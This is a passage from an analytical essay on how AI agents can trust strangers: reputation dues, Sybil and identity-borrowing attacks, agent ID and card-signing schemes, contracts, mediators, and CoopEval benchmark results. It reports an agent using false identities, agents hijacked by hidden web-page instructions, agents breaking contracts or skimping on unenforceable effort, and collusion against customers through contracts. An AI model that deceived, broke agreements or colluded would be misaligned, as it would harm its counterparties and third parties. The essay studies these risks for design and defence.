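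Dues have to rise with the temptation to cheat. To stop a seller from cheating on an order s times the usual size and then renaming itself, d has to be at least sG/δ. At nine times the usual size, the minimum is 10, which is all that an honest agent with δ = 0.9 expects to earn. Above nine times, even a permanent record doesn't deter theft. Free names don't change that limit, but as orders approach it, honest newcomers have less and less reason to join the market.

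### Many names and borrowed names

Dues only deter an agent from discarding its name. An operator can also run many names at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. If buyers blacklist an agent after three others accuse it, an operator needs only three names to get a competitor blacklisted. It would lose about 3.3 in dues once and could then use the names repeatedly. It may lose less than that. Agents in Friedman and Resnick's model can't choose their partners, but in a real market an operator's new names could deal with its old ones. The dues would then go to the operator itself, and the sham deals would give the new names good records.

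Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, mention a fraud of this kind, in which somebody generated music with software, streamed it through many fake accounts and took millions of dollars from Spotify.

A mimic can also borrow the name of an agent that people already trust. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between forging an ID and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. A digital signature from the issuer exposes a forgery, but catching a misused genuine ID requires tying the ID to each message the agent sends. Neither measure helps if the owner lends the name willingly, although owners may hesitate because a borrower that cheats would damage the name. Dues for newcomers make this attack more attractive because they make an established name worth more to a thief or a buyer.

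Many agents identify themselves with an API key, a secret string of characters, and anyone who steals the key can act as the agent. According to Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?*, the security firm DataDome found that about 80% of the websites it tested let through agents with spoofed identities. DataDome sells protection against such agents, so the figure needs independent confirmation. Agents may also invent identities. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an agent used false identities when dealing with a real person.

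### One copy's defection and a developer's policy

An agent that exists for a single task has no time to build a record, but its developer can build one. If five developers each supply 2,000 copies of their own agent, an agent meets any particular copy about once in 10,000 rounds, but it meets some copy from any particular developer about once in five rounds.

Economists call the standing of such a group its collective reputation. In Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), this reputation reflects the average past behaviour of the group's members, and it matters because outsiders see each member's record only imperfectly. Outsiders who saw every record perfectly could ignore the group's reputation, but if neither they nor the group saw anything individuals did, no member would have a reason to protect it.

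Suppose a developer's copies make n deals per round, and model the developer as if it received their payoffs. One copy cheats once and gains G. If buyers trace this to the developer with probability π and then refuse to deal with any of its copies again, the expected loss is πnδ/(1 − δ). With a million deals per round, G = 1 and δ = 0.9, the expected loss exceeds the gain if π is above one in nine million.

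If the developer has all its copies cheat, it gains nG in that round and loses at most nδ/(1 − δ) later. The number of deals, n, cancels out, so the policy is unprofitable only if δ/(1 − δ) is at least G, the same condition as for a single seller with a single buyer. A large volume of business can make one betrayal very unprofitable, but it gives a developer that is about to withdraw its product no extra reason to stay honest.

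Deterring a single betrayal also requires buyers to react very strongly to it. If one deal in 10,000 goes wrong by accident, a million deals per round produce 100 failures, and buyers who dropped a developer over any one of them would soon have nobody left to deal with. They might instead give each developer business in proportion to its average conduct in the previous round. A developer that defected one extra time would then lose one deal in the next round. That loss is worth 0.9, slightly less than the 1 gained by cheating, and the volume of business again makes no difference.

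Volume therefore deters a single betrayal only if buyers treat that betrayal as evidence about the developer's other copies. They have better grounds for doing so with software than with people, because two copies of a model have the same weights, and a situation that led one to cheat may well lead the other to cheat too. An employee's dishonesty is much weaker evidence about the other employees.

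Another difficulty is that the owner of a copy that cheats keeps the money, while the developer and its honest customers suffer from the damaged reputation. Tirole describes a similar problem in a firm. Someone who buys a car doesn't know who built it and judges only the brand, but workers still take care because the firm may fire them if it catches them doing bad work. A developer can likewise close the account of a customer whose agent cheats. This threat is stronger when the developer has a good reputation, because access to a trusted model is then worth keeping. It is weak if the customer can open another account the next day, which is the same problem that free names create.

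### How one bad period can last

Tirole also showed that a group can get stuck with a bad reputation. In a made-up example based on the 1993 version of the model, 10% of sellers are always honest, 20% always cheat and 70% are opportunists that do whatever earns more. A tenth of the sellers leave each round, and new ones in the same proportions replace them. Buyers learn of a seller's past cheating half the time and don't know how long the seller has been in the market. They place a large order if they are at least 75% sure the seller will be honest, and a small one otherwise. A seller earns 1 more per round from large orders than from small ones, and can gain an extra 0.4 by cheating on either.

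If the opportunists are honest, 88% of the sellers not known to have cheated can be trusted, so buyers place large orders with them. An opportunist that started cheating would gain 4 over its expected lifetime and lose 4.5 in large orders, so it stays honest. If the opportunists cheat, only 17% of the sellers not known to have cheated can be trusted. Buyers then place only small orders, and the opportunists have nothing to gain from honesty. Either situation can last indefinitely.

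Suppose the market starts in the good situation and every opportunist cheats in one round because of an unusual temptation. These sellers go on cheating, since in this example a second offence doesn't make a seller any more likely to be found out than the first. Even if all the opportunists that arrive later were honest, buyers would not regain enough confidence for large orders until the thirteenth round. A new opportunist gains 2.9 by cheating through the 12 rounds of suspicion and loses at most 1.4 afterwards, so it cheats too. The next arrivals face the same suspicion and also cheat, so the market never recovers.

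Tirole found that a short crackdown may not help either, because honest behaviour has to last long enough for suspicion to fade. A firm can then recover only by dismissing its whole workforce, including honest workers, which is usually too expensive. A developer may be able to do the equivalent cheaply by replacing every copy of a bad model on its own servers overnight, but it still has to convince buyers that the new model is different.

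### Why the developer's name can mislead

A buyer can infer less from a developer's name than from a car maker's brand, because other people can change the product after it leaves the developer. An agent's owner writes its instructions, so two copies of the same model can behave very differently. An attacker may also have hijacked one copy by hiding instructions in a web page it read. Even unaltered models from one developer may differ, as Meta's two Llama models did in the games run by Lekeas and Stamatopoulos.

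Third parties also fine-tune models, or train them further for their own purposes. Chan and colleagues (2024) suggest giving a fine-tuned model its own identifier, linked to the original model's. This works if the developer or a hosting company does the fine-tuning and can record it. But anyone can download an open-weight model, alter it and run it privately, and the original developer can't see the change or withdraw the copy. An owner may also combine models from two developers in one agent without either developer noticing.

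Updates are harder to handle because the model may change while the name stays the same. Suppose a seller was honest in 99% of its first 1,000 deals, but cheats in a fifth of its deals after an update. After 50 more deals, its overall score is still 98.1%. If every update starts a new record instead, a developer can get rid of a bad record by releasing a new version, and buyers have to treat each version as a newcomer. A reputation system could show both the developer's long record and the current version's short one, but buyers would still have to decide how far to trust a new version with a good predecessor.

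Documentation can become outdated in the same way. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card, which describes the model's properties and risks.

### Tying agents to someone accountable

Researchers began to propose identifiers for agents in early 2024. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested marking some of an agent's outputs so that others could link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company running it (the deployer). Chan, Kolt and colleagues then proposed that an ID might have one part for the system and another for the instance, roughly one user's conversation with the model. The ID could also link to the system card, past incidents and the IDs of any agents that this one had created. If an agent created others to make scam calls, investigators could follow the links from one of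 them back to the original agent and its user.

A partner can rely on an ID only if it arrives unaltered, comes from the claimed issuer and belongs to the agent that presents it. Existing cryptography can help with all three conditions. The partner also has to trust the issuer. Chan and colleagues left aside whether the issuer is trustworthy and whether the information in the ID is accurate.

Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish identity binding from certification. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. This can make others more willing to deal with the agent, because they can seek compensation if it harms them. Certification covers the agent itself, such as which tools it can use or how it behaves. It is much harder, because nobody can yet give meaningful general guarantees about how an agent will behave. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers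 can also be careless or captured, citing TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without it.

By late 2026, parts of this were in use. In the Agent-to-Agent (A2A) protocol, each agent publishes a card, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a file stating who the agent is, what it can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. Version 1.0 lets the publisher sign the card. Without a signature, an attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that orders go to the attacker. But signing is optional, and *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the open-source agent framework AG2, treats the client's signature check as a separate option. A mimic can also sign its card with its own key. As *A2A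 Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out, whoever checks the signature still has to decide which signers to accept.

Payment companies have their own schemes, including Google's AP2, Visa's TAP and Mastercard's Agent Pay. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he argues that payments by agents need verifiable proof of what a person authorised and within what limits. He thinks the question of who or what is on the other end remains unresolved.

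| Scheme | What it can certify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ID | Which instance acted, and who runs it | How the instance will behave next |
| Identity binding | Which person or company answers for the agent | Whether the agent will need answering for |
| Signed A2A card | That the holder of a certain key published this description | Whether the description is true and the holder honest |
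| Proof of payment authority | That a person approved a purchase within certain limits | Whether the seller will deliver what it promised |

Standards bodies are still working on how to verify an AI agent's authority. At a November webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, a World Bank specialist rated existing government systems as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing on whose behalf an agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. Ways to confirm that a particular action is within an agent's authority were still "to be built". The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group to work on this.

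In the United States, a centre at the standards agency NIST published a concept paper in February 2026 and received about 650 responses. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, the centre was still looking for baseline requirements, such as how to tell agents from people and how to confirm that someone has delegated a task to them. The Decentralized Identity Foundation announced a competing open framework called "Know Your Agent" in *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026). If each organisation adopts its own scheme, agents from rival developers may be unable to read each other's IDs.

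These schemes give the injured party somebody to pursue, which lowers the owner's gain from cheating if a court or marketplace then makes the owner pay. None of them checks whether an agent is a mimic, and an identifier doesn't prove which program is running.

### The objection from privacy

If an agent uses the same identifier everywhere, its user can be tracked too. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that agents can reveal far more than web browsing does. An airline's website can record that somebody looked at flights, but an agent's instructions might show that the person has a medical condition, is on a limited budget and is travelling to a job interview that their employer must not know about. If different services can link an agent's activities, they can piece together a good deal of its user's life.

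One reply is that agents can be held accountable without disclosing everything to everyone. Flanagan notes that a service can establish an agent's authority without necessarily learning who granted it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the owner's identity and disclose it only for a legal reason. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, criticises A2A cards for exposing all of an agent's capabilities at once. It would let agents disclose only what a particular partner needs, but it is still in progress and has not been adopted as a standard.

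Friedman and Resnick went further and designed an identifier that is both anonymous and hard to discard. Each person gets exactly one for each marketplace. They explain it with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. The applicant writes a new name on a sheet of paper, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The issuer checks that this person hasn't already had a name for this marketplace and signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper transfers the issuer's signature to the sheet inside.
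3. The applicant opens the envelope and uses the signed sheet as proof that the name is genuine. Not even the issuer knows who has which name.

Software can do the same with a technique called a blind signature. Agents can still use ordinary names, but others then defect against them, so everybody prefers permanent names, and honest newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment at first. For AI agents, the permanent name would have to belong to the owner, because an owner who could get one for each copy would have as many names as before.

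The scheme has some weaknesses. An issuer might guess who owns a name if it appears in the market right after someone applies, so applicants should wait a random length of time before using their new names. People can also apply with someone else's real identity. The designers also have to decide how broadly to define a marketplace. Using one name for all online trade makes a cheat easier to exclude, but it also lets others connect more of an honest user's activities.

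### The objection from market entry

Identity rules can also protect established firms from competition. An entry fee is the simplest way to deter renaming, but Friedman and Resnick show that it works badly when some agents' owners are much richer than others. In a version of their example with δ = 0.9, a fee of about 1.1 deters a poor owner from cheating and renaming. Deterring an owner for whom money matters a hundredth as much takes a fee of about 111, which a poor owner would never pay because honest trade is worth only 10 to them.

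Demanding an ID from a recognised company has a similar effect on people who run their own agents, who could lose access to services or have to switch to a large provider. Some businesses already decide which agents to admit. United Airlines said in November 2026 that it would block unauthorised third-party agents after unintended purchases and misuse of customers' accounts, according to Biometric Update's *Indicio*, which draws on a webinar by a company that sells digital credentials. Delta lets agents book through a customer's account but holds the customer responsible. Blocking keeps out honest newcomers as well as cheats, while Delta's policy lets a new developer's agent compete as long as someone is responsible for what it does.

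Chan and colleagues recommend requiring IDs mainly for high-stakes actions such as large payments, and allowing agents without one to use services at a limited rate. They also suggest a free, automatic service for people who run their own agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. This would remove the barrier to entry, but without a limit on free IDs, a cheat could get as many as it wanted, and newcomers would again have to accept worse treatment until they had earned trust. Free IDs would have to be limited to one per owner, like the permanent names in Friedman and Resnick's scheme, and somebody would have to check who the owners are.

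## Mediators and contracts in place of trust

Two agents can agree in advance on a penalty for defecting if a court or marketplace can make a cheating agent's owner pay it. They can also let a mediator decide for both of them. Either arrangement lets an agent deal with a stranger without first working out whether the stranger is only imitating a trustworthy agent.

### Putting a price on defection

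Suppose the buyer and the seller sign a contract under which whoever defects pays the other an amount t. With the standard values, G = 1 and L = 0.5, and t set at 1.2, an agent's payoffs become:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | 0.7 |
| Agent defects | 0.8 | 0 |

An agent that defects on a cooperator still gets 2 but pays 1.2. One that cooperates with a defector loses 0.5 but receives 1.2. If both defect, the payments cancel. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the partner does. This requires t to be larger than both G and L, so here it must be above 1.

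The share of honest agents no longer matters. A mimic can sign the contract as easily as any other agent, but it loses 1.2 if it then defects, while an honest agent loses nothing by signing. A signal of trustworthiness needs this difference to keep defectors from profiting by copying it. A mimic also gains nothing by refusing to sign, because its partner will then defect or walk away.

Both sides have to agree to the payments. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that payments each player promises without the other's agreement do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

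The calculation also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge recognises junk with probability π and mistakes careful work for junk with probability e, defecting raises the amount an agent can expect to pay by only (π − e)t, so t must exceed 1/(π − e). With a judge that catches 80% of junk but also rejects 30% of good translations, t must exceed 2.

### Handing the decision to a mediator

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates to it, and it publishes its rule in advance. Suppose it cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. Each agent can also decide for itself. Its payoffs are:

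| Agent's choice | Partner delegates | Partner cooperates on its own | Partner defects on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cooperate | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Defect | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Delegating is never worse than either alternative, and it is better than both if the partner also delegates. This is true for any positive G and L and requires no payments. A mimic can falsely promise to delegate, but the mediator detects whether it has delegated, and a mimic that doesn't delegate gets 0 from an agent that does.

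However, if the mediator also cooperated on behalf of a lone delegator, a defector could refuse to delegate and earn 2. An agent that can't tell the two rules apart is easy to exploit.

The arrangement resembles CliqueBot, the program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, except that the mediator runs the shared program, so neither agent has to inspect the other's code. A mediator can release a payment or choose a route for a delivery van, but it can't make the agency's agent translate carefully unless it controls that agent or does the translation itself.

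### Six models under the same arrangements

Tewolde and colleagues built CoopEval, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, to compare these arrangements with repetition and reputation. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played every possible match-up three times and made over 50,000 decisions. The researchers prompted each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral names.

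There were four main games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with G = L = 1
- a public goods game with three players, in which the shared pot grows by half
- a traveler's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, the player with the lower one gets that number plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns

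With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 and saw the last three rounds. With reputation, partners changed at random every round. Reputation− showed players their partner's recent games. Reputation+ also showed the recent games of that partner's past partners, of their past partners, and so on. For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and the players voted on which to use. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

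Each score below is an average over the four games, scaled so that 0 is what a player gets if everyone defects and 1 is what it gets if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Average | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | GPT-5.2 | GPT-4o | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.111 | 0.085 | 0.133 | 0.143 | −0.132 | 0.090 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.624 | 0.627 | 0.650 | 0.588 | 0.496 | 0.535 |
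| Reputation− | 0.321 | 0.375 | 0.284 | 0.200 | 0.325 | 0.344 | 0.399 |
| Reputation+ | 0.227 | 0.273 | 0.146 | 0.089 | 0.281 | 0.259 | 0.315 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.853 | 0.760 | 0.243 | 0.583 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.557 | 1.055 | 1.138 | 0.831 | 0.450 | 0.778 |

A score above 1 means a model took more than its share, through contract payments or by exploiting others. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate, which lowered the average for mediation. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that delegating was the best choice and then chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Claude did worse with contracts than with mediation, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. In the public goods game with contracts, it earned less on average than it would have if everybody had defected, though its results there varied widely.

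Breaking the averages down by game changes the picture somewhat:

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| Reputation− | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Reputation+ | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

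Contracts did better than mediation overall, almost entirely because of the public goods game, the only one with three players. For two strangers in a prisoner's dilemma, contracts and mediation did about equally well.

### Why the results differ when the theory doesn't

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues proved that if a game has an outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium, then repetition, Reputation+, mediation and contracts can each make that outcome a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no player would gain by changing its plan at any point, even after somebody has defected. Repetition and Reputation+ also need a high enough chance of further rounds.

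Each proof relies on a threat like grim trigger's. If anyone departs from the preferred outcome or rejects the arrangement, the players return to the worse equilibrium. For Reputation−, the theory gives only an ordinary equilibrium, in which players might not want to carry out the threat when the time came. The same is true of repetition and Reputation+ when players see only the last few rounds, as they did in the experiments. Everyone defecting also remains an equilibrium under every arrangement.

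The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that a language model will find it. Tewolde suggests that models find contracts and mediators easier to understand than reputation. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator, a model only has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, a model has to interpret its partner's history, predict what the partner will do and then choose a response.

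A single good proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts left players with no reason to defect, whatever the others did. The experiment also enforced every contract and carried out every mediator's rule perfectly, whereas players had to enforce cooperation themselves under repetition and reputation. Part of the gap between the scores therefore comes from perfect enforcement.

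For agents that meet as strangers, the most important comparison is between repetition, where partners stay the same, and reputation, where partners change every round but players can see one another's records. The average fell from 0.587 under repetition to at most 0.321 under reputation. In the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma, every model except the two Gemini models defected at least half the time in the first round. Under reputation, models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history.

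Reputation+, which shows more of the past, lowered the average further, to 0.227. The extra information should help an agent tell whether a partner's past defection was justified, but Tewolde suggests that it can become clutter. Under reputation, 58% of the models' explanations mentioned uncertainty about what other players would do, more than under any other arrangement.

However, the evidence that more information does harm is mixed. Tewolde and colleagues reran the prisoner's dilemma with different history lengths and chances of another round, and Reputation+ did better than Reputation− in two of the five settings. With two visible rounds, for example, Reputation+ scored 0.54 and Reputation− scored 0.49. Reputation−'s score fell from 0.54 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose from 0.7 to 0.9. This is the opposite of what the theory predicts, and it suggests that the models weren't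 acting to protect their records.

### Selection among the models

Tewolde and colleagues also ran replicator dynamics for 1,000 steps, starting with equal shares of all six models.

| Arrangement | Average score at the start | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without an arrangement, GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated regularly, died out, so the average fell. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably took over. Over one run of the public goods game with contracts, Qwen's payoff went from second-highest to second-lowest, presumably because the players it had profited from had become rarer.

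Selection favoured mimics in the population of strangers because exploiting a cooperator brought a higher payoff than cooperating. A good contract or mediator removes that advantage. But selection can only spread strategies that are already present, and none of the six models was a deliberate mimic. Reputation has no selection result because the reputation games had no fixed match-ups from which to calculate one.

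Tewolde lists deceptive and exploitative adversaries as a subject of ongoing work, along with the risk that stronger agents will exploit weaker ones. The ranking therefore doesn't measure how well each arrangement withstands mimics. It also compares particular designs, and Tewolde expects that others could change the order. For instance, reputation might work better if agents could first agree on what counts as a justified defection.

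### What a contract can't cover

Suppose a contract requires a faithful translation of a manual by tomorrow. If the manual's safety warnings contain a dangerous error, the translator should stop and ask, but the contract still requires a faithful translation by the same deadline. Nobody can list every such case in advance, and some of the cases people do foresee can't be verified afterwards.

Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that no contract between selfish agents can avoid some loss when the best action differs between situations that the contract's terms can't distinguish. Any single rule covering those situations is wrong for some of them. If, under every possible contract, the best outcome fails to be an equilibrium in at least one situation, the average loss is at least the probability of the rarest situation times the smallest loss from not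 doing what is best.

That theorem assumes much of what it concludes, since it starts from situations in which no contract makes the best outcome an equilibrium. More useful are two conditions under which Huang and colleagues show that this happens:

- *Cheating leaves the same evidence as honest work.* If the judge can't tell plausible junk from a careful translation, the seller pays the same either way and still gains 1 by cheating.
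- *The penalty is too small.* If the most the seller can pay is 0.8, it earns 1.2 by cheating and 1 by working honestly.

Huang and colleagues accept that the loss can disappear if a contract can cover everything that matters or if payments for the right outcome are unlimited, but they consider fully verifiable dealings unrealistic.

They propose building prosocial agents, which value other agents' payoffs as well as their own. With the standard values, defecting on a cooperator raises an agent's payoff by 1 and lowers its partner's by 1.5. An agent that values its partner's payoff at least two thirds as much as its own will therefore cooperate without a contract.

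In a test of this, five models played a prisoner's dilemma in which each player also chose between high and low effort. Contracts could refer to cooperation but not to effort. The models negotiated for up to five turns. In one condition, nobody enforced the agreement. In another, a model turned it into a program that could impose fines, transfer points or override a player's choice. The table shows how often a pair reached the highest possible total payoff, as a percentage averaged over the five models.

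| Instruction to both players | No contract | Unenforced agreement | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 0.0 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| No such instruction | 9.2 | 88.7 | 87.3 |
| Maximise the group's payoff | 99.5 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

With an enforced contract, selfish pairs cooperated about 82% of the time but often skimped on effort, which the contract couldn't enforce. In a version without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial pairs fell from 60 percentage points to 16, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

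Huang and colleagues also had five agents share a fishing ground for up to 12 months. With steady regrowth, the most they could take sustainably was 600 fish. Making all five agents prosocial instead of selfish raised the total catch by about 120 fish. Enforced contracts didn't raise the catch, because agents set their limits too low and seldom renegotiated them. Even with enforcement, selfish agents tried to take more than their limit in 28% of rounds.

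Agents told to maximise the group's payoff unsurprisingly achieved a high one. I find the middle row of the table more informative. Models with no instruction about whose payoff to maximise mostly kept an unenforced agreement, but they mostly broke it when told to maximise their own payoff.

### Sincere agents and their imitators

In these experiments, selfish and prosocial agents differed only in a prompt instruction, which a partner from a rival developer wouldn't see. A mimic could negotiate like a prosocial agent and then put less effort into anything the contract couldn't cover.

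These prosocial agents are also easy to exploit. An agent that cooperates with a defector loses 0.5 while the defector gains 2, so an agent that values others' payoffs at two thirds of its own would cooperate even with a known defector. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single defector can cause a group to collapse and can earn more than the others. They suggest that agents inspect one another's source code for prosociality before working together. Agents would then need proof that the code they inspect is the code that runs, and nobody can yet reliably detect prosociality from a neural network's weights.

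Prosociality therefore brings back the problem of telling sincere agents from mimics, but a contract can reduce the loss from trusting a mimic. Suppose a contract guarantees a readable translation, though not a careful one, and this lowers the buyer's loss to a dishonest seller from 0.5 to 0.1. The buyer then does better by dealing with strangers than by refusing them if more than 9% of sellers are honest, compared with a third without the contract. The buyer still has to trust the seller, but only for the part of the work that can't be verified under the contract.

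### Who enforces the contract

Language-model agents can't be relied on to hold themselves to contracts. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) found that they broke contracts when it was convenient. The paper concludes that compliance will need real institutional incentives, since owners may otherwise encourage their agents to defect for extra profit. The agents also negotiated less valuable contracts than a simple concession rule did, and left out many contingencies that they could have written in ordinary language.

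Rival developers are poorly placed to judge a dispute between their agents, because each may have a customer on only one side of the deal. A court is more neutral, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes extending contract and agency law to AI agents so that compliance doesn't depend on their goodwill. But suing over one bad translation would usually cost more than the translation itself.

A marketplace can act faster if it holds a deposit from each agent. At t = 1.2, an agent with 1,000 open deals would have to deposit 1,200, more than the 1,000 it would earn by completing them honestly. The marketplace also has to know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) raises this difficulty for contracts that agents negotiate themselves. Turning an agreement into code makes enforcement automatic, but the code may not match the agreement. Huang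 and colleagues did not measure how often the two matched.

Both agents also have to trust the enforcer. A dishonest mediator could cooperate for one agent and defect for the other. The defecting agent would gain 2 and the cooperating agent would lose 0.5. A marketplace that runs its own trading agents would have a motive to do this. Still, one mediator is easier to audit than thousands of unfamiliar agents.

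### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

Contracts and mediators work just as well for agents that want to cheat outsiders. Suppose two translation agencies' agents bid for the publisher's order. Each would gain by undercutting the other, so a low bid counts as defection between the sellers. Their mistrust of each other protects the publisher. But if they sign a contract that penalizes undercutting by more than it gains, both will bid high and the publisher will overpay.

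One of the games in CoopEval, the traveler's dilemma, already has this form. Tewolde and colleagues describe it as two sellers setting prices, where the seller with the lower price wins more of the market. Cooperation in this game means that both choose the highest price. Contracts raised the average score from 0.06 to 0.71, which counts as a success in the benchmark but would be bad for the sellers' customers, who aren't players in the game.

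Tewolde argues that evaluations should identify who benefits from cooperation and who loses from it, and lists collusion against third parties as another subject of ongoing work. A marketplace could refuse to enforce contracts between agents bidding for the same order, but the bidders could still have their contract enforced elsewhere.
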